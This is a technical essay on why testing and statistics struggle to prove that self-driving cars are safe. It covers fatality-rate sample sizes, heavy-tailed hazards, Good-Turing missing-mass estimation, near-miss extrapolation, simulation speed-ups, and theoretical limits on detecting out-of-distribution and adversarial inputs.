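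Passing the test would also show only that the death rate is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need to observe 96 deaths to estimate the rate itself to within 20 per cent. The chance variation in a count of $x$ events is about $\sqrt{x}$, so the relative error at 95 per cent confidence is $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, which falls to 0.2 when $x$ is 96. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 40 years of driving by Waymo's fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because Americans reported 77 per 100 million miles. A few million miles are therefore informative, so operators can already publish meaningful injury rates.

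An onboard assessor needs finer numbers than any of these because it must estimate the danger in current conditions. If one mile in 1,000 is at night in fog, 300 million miles include only 300,000 such miles. Completing those without a death rules out only death rates above 1 per 100,000 miles, which is almost 1,000 times the average human rate. Each further condition, such as roadworks, leaves fewer relevant miles.

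### What aircraft engineers had already found

Aircraft engineers encountered the same limit a generation earlier. Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock's article mentions neither of the two papers that had established this limit.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers failures too rare to measure by testing. Suppose flight software is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, it would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testers with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

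Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one program, each bug removed cut the probability of failure to roughly a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough. The later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

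Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after software has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. If failures strike at a constant unknown rate, the probability of surviving a further time $t$ is

$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

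Setting $t=t_0$ gives one half, so after 275 million miles without a death, this observer would give even odds that the next 275 million will also pass without one. To give even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without one. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the wait, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs, which need their own justification.

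Estimating the risk is less hopeless for cars than for aircraft because cars are held to a much lower standard of safety. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 in 10 million hours, just outside the region below 1 in 10 million that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. If cars had to meet the standard of 1 in a billion hours that applies to some aircraft equipment, the rule of three would require 3 billion hours of driving, or 75 billion miles, which would take Waymo's fleet about 360 years.

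### Two tests of a billion miles

Littlewood and Strigini mention some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. Fixing one such fault barely improves reliability. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, applied this idea to road vehicles using two hypothetical cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Its makers test it for a billion miles, record about 1,000 surprises, and fix every kind they have seen. The two cases differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are.

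With 100 kinds, each occurs once every 100 million miles and comes up about ten times during the test. The probability of missing a given kind is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The makers will almost certainly see all 100, and if every fix works, none of the 100 will remain.

With 100,000 kinds, each occurs once every 100 billion miles. A given kind has about a 1 per cent chance of coming up during the test:

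$$1-e^{-0.01}\approx 0.00995$$

After a billion miles of driving and a thousand recorded surprises, the makers have seen and fixed about 995 kinds, and 99,005 remain. The car now meets a surprise once every 1.01 million miles instead of once every million, which makes it 1 per cent safer.

More driving reduces the rate of surprises very slowly. To halve it, the makers would have to see half of the kinds of surprise, which takes 69 billion miles, or more than 300 years for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. Koopman's second case is an extreme version of a heavy tail, a distribution in which many individually rare events together make up a large share of the probability. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety only by driving and fixing the failures that occur.

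Both calculations make optimistic assumptions about the fixes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can put an upper limit on the harm from a bad fix. If 1 fix in 100 added a surprise as frequent as all the fixed ones combined, the second car would end up more dangerous than it began.

### Estimating the probability of what nobody has seen

The makers in Koopman's example don't know which case they are in. They have a log of 1,000 surprises, and the rate is one per million miles either way. What they need is the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of event that have not yet appeared in the data. If kind $x$ has probability $p(x)$ and has appeared $N_x$ times in $n$ surprises, the missing mass is

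$$M_n=\sum_{x:\,N_x=0}p(x)$$

It is the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind. The makers can't calculate it directly, because they know neither the unseen kinds nor their probabilities. But they can estimate it with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised while working on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimator counts the kinds that have appeared exactly once and divides by the number of observations:

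$$G_n=\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{n}$$

This works because the only surprises in the log that would have been new to somebody who had the other 999 are those whose kind appears exactly once. The next surprise should be new about as often as the logged ones would have been, so the share of such surprises in the log estimates that chance.

The estimator separates Koopman's two cases at once:

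| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 0 | 990 |
| Good-Turing estimate | 0 | 0.99 |
| True missing mass | 0.00005 | 0.99 |
| Miles per surprise after all fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The makers of the second car can multiply the estimate of 0.99 by their rate of one surprise per million miles to get one new kind of surprise per 1.01 million miles. This is Koopman's figure, and they can calculate it without knowing that there are 100,000 kinds. The calculation also quantifies Kaplan and Garrick's extra category for unlisted scenarios.

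A limit on the share of each unseen kind would not have revealed the problem. With 1,000 surprises, Painsky's method guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that no unseen kind accounts for more than about 0.8 per cent of all surprises. That holds in the second case, where each unseen kind accounts for only 0.001 per cent, but the 99,005 unseen kinds together account for about 99 per cent.

### Why no estimator works everywhere

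*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator, including Good-Turing, works for every distribution. An estimator works if, given enough data, the ratio of its estimate to the true missing mass is as close to 1 as required, with as high a probability as required. This is a test of relative error. An estimate of 1 in a million when the truth is 5 in a million is off by only 4 in a million, but it understates the risk fivefold for a car that relies on it.

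The idea of the proof fits a small example. Suppose that the rarest surprise in a fleet's log is a loose horse on the road, and that no car has yet met a loose cow. Horses and cows together have a probability of 4 units, and all the rarer kinds of surprise together have another 4. Now imagine two worlds:

- In the first world, horses have 1 unit and cows 3. The unseen kinds are cows and everything rarer, so the missing mass is 3 + 4 = 7 units.
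- In the second world, horses have 3 units and cows 1. The missing mass is 1 + 4 = 5 units.

The fleet's log can be the same in both worlds, containing only the common surprises and one or two horses. The estimator's only input is the log, so it returns the same number in both. The correct number is 7 in the first world and 5 in the second, so any estimate is wrong in at least one of them, and a number in between is wrong in both.

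With more driving, the log will eventually include a cow, but by then a rarer pair of surprises will pose the same problem that horses and cows did. In Mossel and Ohannessian's construction, each pair is half as probable as the one before, so however long the log gets, some pair is only just common enough to appear in it. They show that the ambiguous log has a probability of at least 2 in 10,000 at each of an infinite sequence of growing sample sizes. For any estimator, they can then choose how each pair is split so that the estimator keeps failing on a single distribution.

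The guaranteed failure is small, a relative error above 1 in 10,000 with a probability above 1 in 10,000, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to tighten these figures. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a particular fleet's estimate is badly wrong, but it does show that data alone can never guarantee a good one. An engineer who wants a guarantee has to assume something about the distribution. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) later gave a simpler proof, which also fails only if the tail is heavy enough.

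Heavy tails caused all the trouble in Koopman's second case, but they help here because the estimate depends on the number of kinds seen exactly once. When each kind is half as probable as the last, only a few kinds at a time are rare enough to have appeared just once and common enough to have appeared at all. Their number averages about 1.4 whether the log holds a thousand surprises or a billion. Because this count varies between 0, 1, 2 and 3, the estimate's relative error doesn't shrink as the log grows. In Koopman's second case the count is 990, and chance moves the estimate of 0.99 by only about half a percentage point.

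Ayed and colleagues worked out how fast the Good-Turing estimate improves for power laws, in which the $j$-th most common kind has a probability proportional to $j^{-1/\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. The estimate's relative error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/2}$, and no other estimator can improve on that rate for all such distributions. Halving the error takes 16 times as many surprises when $\alpha=0.5$, but only about four times as many when $\alpha$ is close to 1. A car facing a heavier tail therefore has more unseen danger, but its makers need less additional data to improve their estimate of it.

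### Surprises that nobody noticed

The Good-Turing estimator uses only surprises that somebody noticed and recorded. Koopman's first case could also include a second group of dangers, as frequent in total as the first, that leave no trace in any log, such as children who step back behind parked vans at the last moment. The log would still contain 100 kinds of surprise, each about ten times, and the estimate would still be 0, even though half of all surprises would be of kinds that nobody had seen.

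The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort what they notice. It is higher if they file a mattress, a ladder and a sofa on the road as three kinds of hazard, each seen once, than if they file all three as "object on the road". Neither way of sorting is correct in itself. Before they count, the engineers have to choose between them by testing whether a fix for the mattress also works for the sofa.

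A last condition is that surprises are drawn independently from a distribution that does not change. A log from before electric scooters arrived in a city cannot be used to estimate how often they will cause trouble, even if every kind of surprise in the log has appeared ten times.

### Learning from near misses

Because crashes are rare, engineers often estimate crash risk from near misses, which are far more common. They do this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of records.

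Suppose that a car records the shortest time gap between itself and another road user in every encounter. A gap of zero is a crash, and the engineers treat any gap under one second as a near miss. Let $y$ be the amount by which the gap falls short of one second, so that a crash means $y=1$. For a wide class of distributions, extreme value theory shows that values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

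$$P(\text{shortfall}>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as $y$ increases, and the shape $\xi$ describes how heavy the tail is. When $\xi$ is 0, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. The engineers fit $\sigma$ and $\xi$ to the near misses, then use the formula to calculate the probability of a crash at $y=1$.

This last step is very sensitive to the shape. In an invented example with 100 near misses and a scale of 0.1 seconds, three shapes give the following results.

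| Shape $\xi$ | Near misses expected with a gap under 0.7 seconds | Probability that a near miss becomes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1 in 1,000 |

A hundred near misses are too few to reliably distinguish a shape of 3 from 5, or 5 from 7, yet the hazard's estimated probability ranges from zero to one in a thousand depending on which shape is correct. With 10,000 near misses, engineers could tell the three shapes apart.

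Even with plenty of data, the method assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a car that follows others too closely, where a slightly shorter gap would turn a near miss into a collision. It is wrong for the washed-out culvert, because cars cross the hollow road without any sensor recording a reduced margin, until one falls in. Koopman and colleagues similarly object that predicting fatal crashes from minor ones requires first showing that a self-driving car's crashes follow the same pattern as a human driver's. The pattern could differ if the car's makers removed the frequent small errors but left the rare large ones.

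Mossel and Ohannessian also extend their theorem to show that no method can learn, for every continuous distribution, the probability that the next value will exceed all the values so far. Extreme value theory avoids this limit by assuming that the tail has a regular form, but near misses alone can't confirm that the form still holds at the severity of a crash.

### Simulating rare events faster

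A simulator can produce more crashes than the road does by making dangerous events common and then correcting for it. The technique is called importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a scenario on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, then

$$P(\text{crash})=\sum_{x}q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,P(\text{crash}\mid x)$$

Each simulated crash has the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. The $q(x)$ in the weight cancels the $q(x)$ from sampling, so the result is the true crash probability as long as the simulator includes every scenario that can lead to a crash.

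Suppose that one encounter in a million involves a sudden cut-in by another car, and that one cut-in in ten ends in a crash. Ordinary simulation would need 10 million encounters for each crash. Now let the simulator produce a cut-in half the time. In 1,000 runs there are 500 cut-ins and about 50 crashes, each with a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 2 in a million:

$$\frac{50\times 0.000002}{1{,}000}=10^{-7}$$

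This is the correct probability, 1 in 10 million, from 1,000 runs instead of the 500 million that 50 crashes would otherwise take.

Choosing $q$ well is difficult in real traffic, where a crash depends on what several vehicles do over many seconds. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated vehicles around the car to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They removed the uneventful stretches from the training data to focus learning on the critical ones. When they drove a real automated car on test tracks among these simulated vehicles, the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as with ordinary driving behaviour.

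With this speed-up, the 275 million miles of Kalra and Paddock's test shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the estimate is only accurate if $p(x)$ is right. If $p(x)$ assumes that cut-ins happen once in a million encounters and they actually happen once in 100,000, the estimated crash probability is ten times too low, and more runs make it more precise without correcting the error. The frequencies have to come from records of real driving, so the rule of three applies to them too. If a manoeuvre is missing from a million recorded encounters, its true frequency could still be as high as 3 in a million.

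Testers must also be able to trust the simulator and the check that decides whether a run went well. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the remaining doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the procedure for judging results. Butler and Finelli had already observed that judging whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

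A scenario that nobody put into the simulator has a probability of zero there, and no choice of $q$ can change that. Koopman objects that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. In the case with 100,000 kinds of surprise, if engineers think of 1,000 of them, simulate each one a million times and fix them all, they achieve a reduction of 1 per cent, about the same as from a billion miles of road testing. The reduction is larger only if a fix also works for surprises that nobody has simulated.

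## Can a system learn in principle to recognise inputs unlike its training data?

Developers who cannot list or simulate every hazard could instead build a detector that flags any input unlike the training data. For a self-driving car, the detector would need only examples of ordinary driving, not of hazards such as floods or sofas on the road. No such detector can be guaranteed to work on every kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input, however much data it learns from. A guarantee is possible only if developers can assume something about how OOD inputs differ from familiar ones, for instance that the two are always at least a certain distance apart.

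### The learning problem

The detector learns from samples of one distribution, $D_{in}$, which describes familiar inputs. In operation it receives a mixture of familiar inputs and inputs from an unknown distribution, $D_{out}$:

$$D_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,D_{in}+\alpha\,D_{out}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of OOD inputs. For each input, the detector $h$ must decide which distribution it came from. Its risk is the share of inputs that it gets wrong:

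$$R(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R_{in}(h)+\alpha\,R_{out}(h)$$

$R_{in}$ is the false-alarm rate, and $R_{out}$ is the share of OOD inputs that the detector lets through.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a learning method can recognise inputs unlike its training data. It defines the problem as learnable if, as training data accumulate, the method's expected risk approaches the lowest risk that any permitted detector could achieve, at a known rate and for every pair of distributions that the developers consider possible. Ordinary classifiers can meet this standard for all distributions because their training data include examples of every class, whereas an out-of-distribution detector has to separate two classes after seeing only one of them.

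### When familiar and OOD inputs overlap

Fang and colleagues first prove that the problem is not learnable if every pair of distributions is possible. This is because some pairs overlap, meaning the same input can come from either distribution.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the training images show a white cloud over the road, and that the cloud is always steam from a drain. In operation, half of all out-of-distribution inputs show an identical cloud, but it is smoke from a burning car. The detector classifies every other input correctly, so its risk depends only on how it classifies images with clouds.

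| Share of OOD inputs | Risk if it accepts clouds | Risk if it flags clouds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.0% | 0.9% |

It is better to accept clouds if out-of-distribution inputs are rare and to flag them if such inputs are common. The training images are the same in both cases, so a system cannot learn which to do from any number of them.

Knowing $\alpha$ would solve the problem in this example, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones and does not depend on $\alpha$. The best ranking for detecting smoke puts clouds at the top, as the most suspicious inputs, while the best ranking for detecting spilled oil that looks like a wet patch puts wet patches there. Only one can be at the top, and the training data do not show which.

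### When they do not overlap

Detection can be unlearnable even when no input can come from both the training distribution and the unfamiliar one. Fang and colleagues show that this is the case for detectors of limited flexibility, such as neural networks of a fixed size, if they can accept infinitely many different inputs. For standard fully connected networks, they found that detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

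Digital images meet that condition, but a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels can take about $10^{72{,}247}$ different values. A detector could in theory memorise every familiar image it has seen and flag all others. Its false-alarm rate would be the missing mass of familiar images, which would stay close to 1 for any fleet because a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on flexibility and relaxed the standard of success. They distinguish two standards:

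- Under uniform learnability, the developers can calculate before collecting any data how many samples will be enough.
- Under non-uniform learnability, the method always stops with a good detector, but the number of samples it needs depends on the unknown distribution and has no upper limit.

They prove that even the weaker, non-uniform standard cannot be met if the developers assume only that the distributions do not overlap. To see why, suppose that two numbers describe each image, so that it becomes a dot on a sheet of paper one metre square, and that 10,000 familiar images are spread evenly over the sheet. The dots are consistent with many possibilities. In one, familiar images can fall anywhere on the sheet and all OOD inputs lie off it. In another, a hole one millimetre wide somewhere between the dots contains no familiar images, and every OOD input falls into it.

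Imagine training images as dots spread evenly over a sheet of paper, which may have a hole where OOD inputs fall. If the hole covers about a millionth of the sheet, ten thousand dots would miss that spot 99 per cent of the time even if there were no hole, so the sheet usually looks the same either way. A detector that accepts the blank paper between the dots will miss every OOD input if there is a hole. One that flags the blank paper will raise a false alarm at almost every new image if there isn't. The detector can't flag only the hole, because the hole could be anywhere. Ten million dots would rule out nearly all holes of this size, but not smaller ones.

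The same reasoning gives a number. Suppose that a method's expected risk is at most $\lambda$ in every world. If all OOD inputs fall at a point $y$ in a hole, accepting $y$ adds $\alpha$ to the risk, so the method can accept $y$ with a probability of at most $\lambda/\alpha$. This holds for every point on the sheet, since any of them could be in a hole. In the world without a hole, the method therefore flags at least a share $1-\lambda/\alpha$ of familiar inputs:

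$$\lambda\geq(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\right)\quad\text{and so}\quad\lambda\geq\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

If one input in ten is out-of-distribution, every method has a risk of at least 9 per cent in some world. Accepting every input, which is the same as having no detector, has a risk of 10 per cent.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri then added assumptions to see which would help. In every row of the table, familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap.

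| Added assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and OOD inputs | Yes | If familiar inputs also have a known maximum spread |
| A smooth density for familiar or OOD inputs | Yes | If familiar inputs also have a known maximum spread |
| A convex region of familiar inputs | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
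| A convex region in which familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The simplest detector uses the minimum distance, $\tau$, as the radius of a ball around each training sample and accepts only inputs that fall inside a ball. By assumption, no OOD input falls inside a ball, so the detector misses none. False alarms become rarer as the balls cover more of the familiar region.

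To calculate how many samples are enough, Garov and Chaudhuri divide that region into cells so small that one sample covers its whole cell. If $n$ numbers describe each input and no two familiar inputs are more than $R$ apart, the number of cells is

$$M<\left(\frac{2\sqrt{n}\,R}{\tau}\right)^n$$

Suppose that $R$ is ten times $\tau$ and that the developers want a risk of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. With two numbers per input, there are at most 800 cells, and about 900,000 samples are enough. With ten numbers, these bounds rise to about $10^{18}$ cells and $5\times10^{21}$ samples. Far fewer samples may be enough for real data, which tend to cluster in a small part of the space, but the developers have to show that their data cluster in this way.

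A smooth density, meaning one that cannot change by more than a known amount over a given distance, works like a softer minimum distance between familiar and OOD inputs. The density of familiar inputs is zero wherever OOD inputs lie. If that density is smooth, it must also be low nearby, so the detector can limit what it accepts to regions where samples are plentiful. If the OOD density is smooth instead, few OOD inputs can lie close to familiar ones, so a detector that accepts only small balls around the samples will accept few OOD inputs. But the developers have no OOD data with which to check how smooth the OOD density is.

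A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If familiar inputs come from a convex region, a detector can accept everything inside the smallest convex region that contains its samples. This fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc, because the accepted region touches that edge only at the samples and so excludes almost every new familiar input. Assuming that familiar inputs have a probability density rules this case out, because the probability that an input lies exactly on the edge is then zero. Raw images probably do not form a convex region, since the midpoint between two street photographs is a double exposure, which no working camera on the car would record.

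### Why low density does not identify an anomaly

Another approach is to estimate the probability density of the training data and flag inputs where it is low. But density measures probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the units in which the system records its data. If $z=f(x)$ is another way to record $x$ without losing information, the densities are related by

$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

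Suppose a car's speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 25 metres per second. Its software could record the speed $v$, the time per metre $1/v$, or the kinetic energy per kilogram $v^2/2$.

| Recorded quantity | Density at 5 m/s | Density at 25 m/s | Less dense, so more "anomalous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.05 | Neither |
| Time per metre | 1.25 | 31.25 | Slow driving |
| Energy per kilogram | 0.01 | 0.002 | Fast driving |

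All three records contain the same information, but a density-based detector would rank the same two moments differently depending on which record it used.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that if the density is positive everywhere, some re-encoding of the data gives every point whatever density one likes. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, and about one in 1,000 is white. A person would notice the white pixels at once, but they occupy a thousandth of the colour volume that the black ones do, so their density is the same. A density detector therefore flags only a few pixels of a particular dark grey.

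An input that could never occur in ordinary driving has a density of zero, and re-encoding it cannot change that. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, therefore attribute detection failures to errors in the estimated density rather than to density itself. They consider a million equally likely ordinary images and a small set of strange ones. If there are 100 strange images and a model wrongly gives them 0.01 per cent of the total probability, each becomes slightly more probable than any ordinary image. The model's average log-probability for ordinary images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, so the error would barely affect the model's score on the usual test. This could explain why models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers.

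Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in a camera makes every image possible, so no region has zero density. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the assumption that such a region exists untestable. The dispute matters little for a safety case, because a developer can neither confirm that the region exists nor measure density accurately enough to rely on it.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any score computed from a single input, there is some OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than chance, even if it is given the true distribution of familiar inputs. For example, if two independent measurements follow standard bell curves, their joint density depends only on the distance from the centre. If a fault moves every point onto a diagonal line without changing that distance, a detector that scores points by their density will flag them exactly as often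 as ordinary ones. The line would be visible in a plot of 100 such points, but a car may have to react before it has collected more than one.

Dividing the density of the familiar data by the density of a second, "background" distribution makes the score independent of the encoding, because the factor $|f'(x)|$ cancels. But developers have to guess what anomalies are like to choose the background. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly derives different detector features from different assumptions about OOD data.

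### Inputs that somebody has tampered with

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network makes a mistake. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting such inputs and classifying them correctly are equally hard, except for a factor of two in the size of the alteration and a possibly enormous amount of computing.

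Suppose that a detector classifies an image of a stop sign correctly, and that it either flags or correctly classifies every version altered by up to $\varepsilon$. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that withstands alterations of up to $\varepsilon/2$:

1. The classifier receives an altered image and runs the detector on it. If the detector does not flag the image, the classifier returns the detector's answer.
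2. Otherwise, it searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one for an image that the detector does not flag. The original stop sign is one, so the search succeeds.
3. The image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from the original. The detector did not flag this image, so it must have classified it correctly, and the classifier returns that answer.

The search would take far too long in a car, but it requires no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, so a claim of strong detection deserves as much suspicion as a claim of strong classification. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector's reported accuracy was 75 per cent against alterations up to a certain size, which implies a classifier with the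 same accuracy against alterations up to half that size, where the best existing classifier achieved only 30 per cent. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade them, and other researchers later broke many of them.

The proof requires a measure of distance in which the size of two changes combined never exceeds the sum of their separate sizes. The area of a sticker is not such a measure, so the theorem does not apply to a sticker that causes a network to wrongly classify a road as empty. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) have since begun to study the question for attackers and defenders with limited computing power in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. Tramèr's construction does not account for that limit.

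The problem of adversarial inputs remains largely unsolved for deployed systems, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The survey proposes accepting only data from authenticated web sources, which might work for a bank that checks loan applications but not for a self-driving car, which has no way to authenticate a street.

### What a designer would have to show

The theorems about OOD detection describe the worst case, in which the distributions are chosen to be as hard as possible for a given method. Ordinary traffic is not chosen this way. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks, despite the pessimistic theory, because the benchmark data satisfy one of the helpful assumptions or because the average case is easier.

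Fang and colleagues also found a condition that makes detection learnable when only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible. Each familiar distribution must have a single detector that does nearly as well as possible against every OOD distribution that could accompany it. They expect this condition to hold for images that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style. They conclude that no one algorithm will work everywhere.

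A designer who relies on this reply must state which assumption holds and in which representation of the data. A sofa may be far from every training image when the detector compares pixels, but close to them in the features of a network that was never trained to distinguish sofas from road surface. The designer must also exclude hazards for which the assumption is plainly false. A road over a hollow culvert can look identical to a sound road, so the distance between their images is zero, and the winter readings from the Italian air sensor fell almost entirely within the range of earlier readings.

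The false-alarm rate is easy to check, because the test needs only fresh recordings of ordinary driving. The share of OOD inputs that the detector misses is much harder to estimate, because no amount of familiar data shows how far away unfamiliar data lie. The designer could collect 300 kinds of hazard not used in training and measure their distances from the training data. If none is closer than $\tau$, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 kinds are closer than $\tau$. But this holds only if the 300 are a random sample of the kinds that the car will meet, and the designer can collect only kinds that somebody has already noticed.

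## Why do learned detectors miss new and rare hazards in practice?

Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs reuse a network that developers trained for another task, such as telling cars from cyclists. They measure the network's confidence or how unusual its internal values are, and both can look normal for a new hazard. Detectors miss rare hazards because a hazard that appears a few times in the training data is not unfamiliar. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept it, although the network may handle it badly. Both failures occur in ordinary tests, not only in the worst cases that the impossibility theorems describe.

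### What the scores measure

A classifier first turns an image into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features. It then combines the features into one number per class, the logit $z_k$, which is larger the better the image fits class $k$. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest detector takes the largest $p_k$ as the network's confidence and flags the image if that value is low. The energy score, $\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$, uses the same logits but also depends on their overall size. An invented example with three classes shows the difference.

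| Image | Logits for car, cyclist, pedestrian | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | 8.0 |
| Sofa on the road | 2, −5, −6 | 0.999 | 2.0 |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 0, 7, 7 | 0.500 | 7.7 |

A detector based on softmax confidence would flag the person pushing a bicycle, which is an everyday sight, but accept the sofa. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and these are the same for the sofa as for the car. The energy score distinguishes the sofa from the car because all the sofa's logits are low. The energy score would fail if the sofa produced the same features as a small van.

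Distance-based detectors work on the features directly. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, here in squared form:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the image's features, $\mu_c$ is the average features of class $c$ in training, and $\Sigma_c$ describes how widely that class's features spread in each direction. An image gets a high score if its features lie far from every class relative to that class's spread.

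An ensemble consists of several networks that developers trained separately for the same task. Its total uncertainty about the class has two parts:

$$H(\text{average prediction})=\text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})+\text{disagreement}$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If two networks both give "car" and "pedestrian" 50 per cent each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. If one network is certain of "car" and the other is certain of "pedestrian", their average prediction is still 50 per cent each, so the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement. An ensemble detector flags images with high disagreement.

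A generative model, finally, learns the density $p(x)$ of the training images, and the detector flags images whose density is low.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Is the network unsure which known class to choose? |
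| Energy | Is the evidence for every known class weak? |
| Feature distance | Are the features far from those of the training images? |
| Ensemble disagreement | Do similarly trained networks choose different classes? |
| Generative likelihood | Does the model give this image a low density? |

### Dogs with the features of cats

Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They then showed it dogs and used the Mahalanobis distance to separate them from the three known classes. This gave an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The network could tell a cat from a truck without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features did not contain that information.

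The researchers checked whether larger networks have the same problem, using four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each network and each set of OOD images, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learned from labelled features of both familiar and OOD images. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary and a more flexible classifier might do better. However, the oracle learned from labelled OOD images, which no real detector has in advance.

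The distance detectors did worse than the oracle because they weigh useful and useless features alike. When the researchers kept only the feature directions that best separated a particular OOD set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set worsened detection of other sets. So developers would need to know what a new hazard looks like to choose the directions for detecting it.

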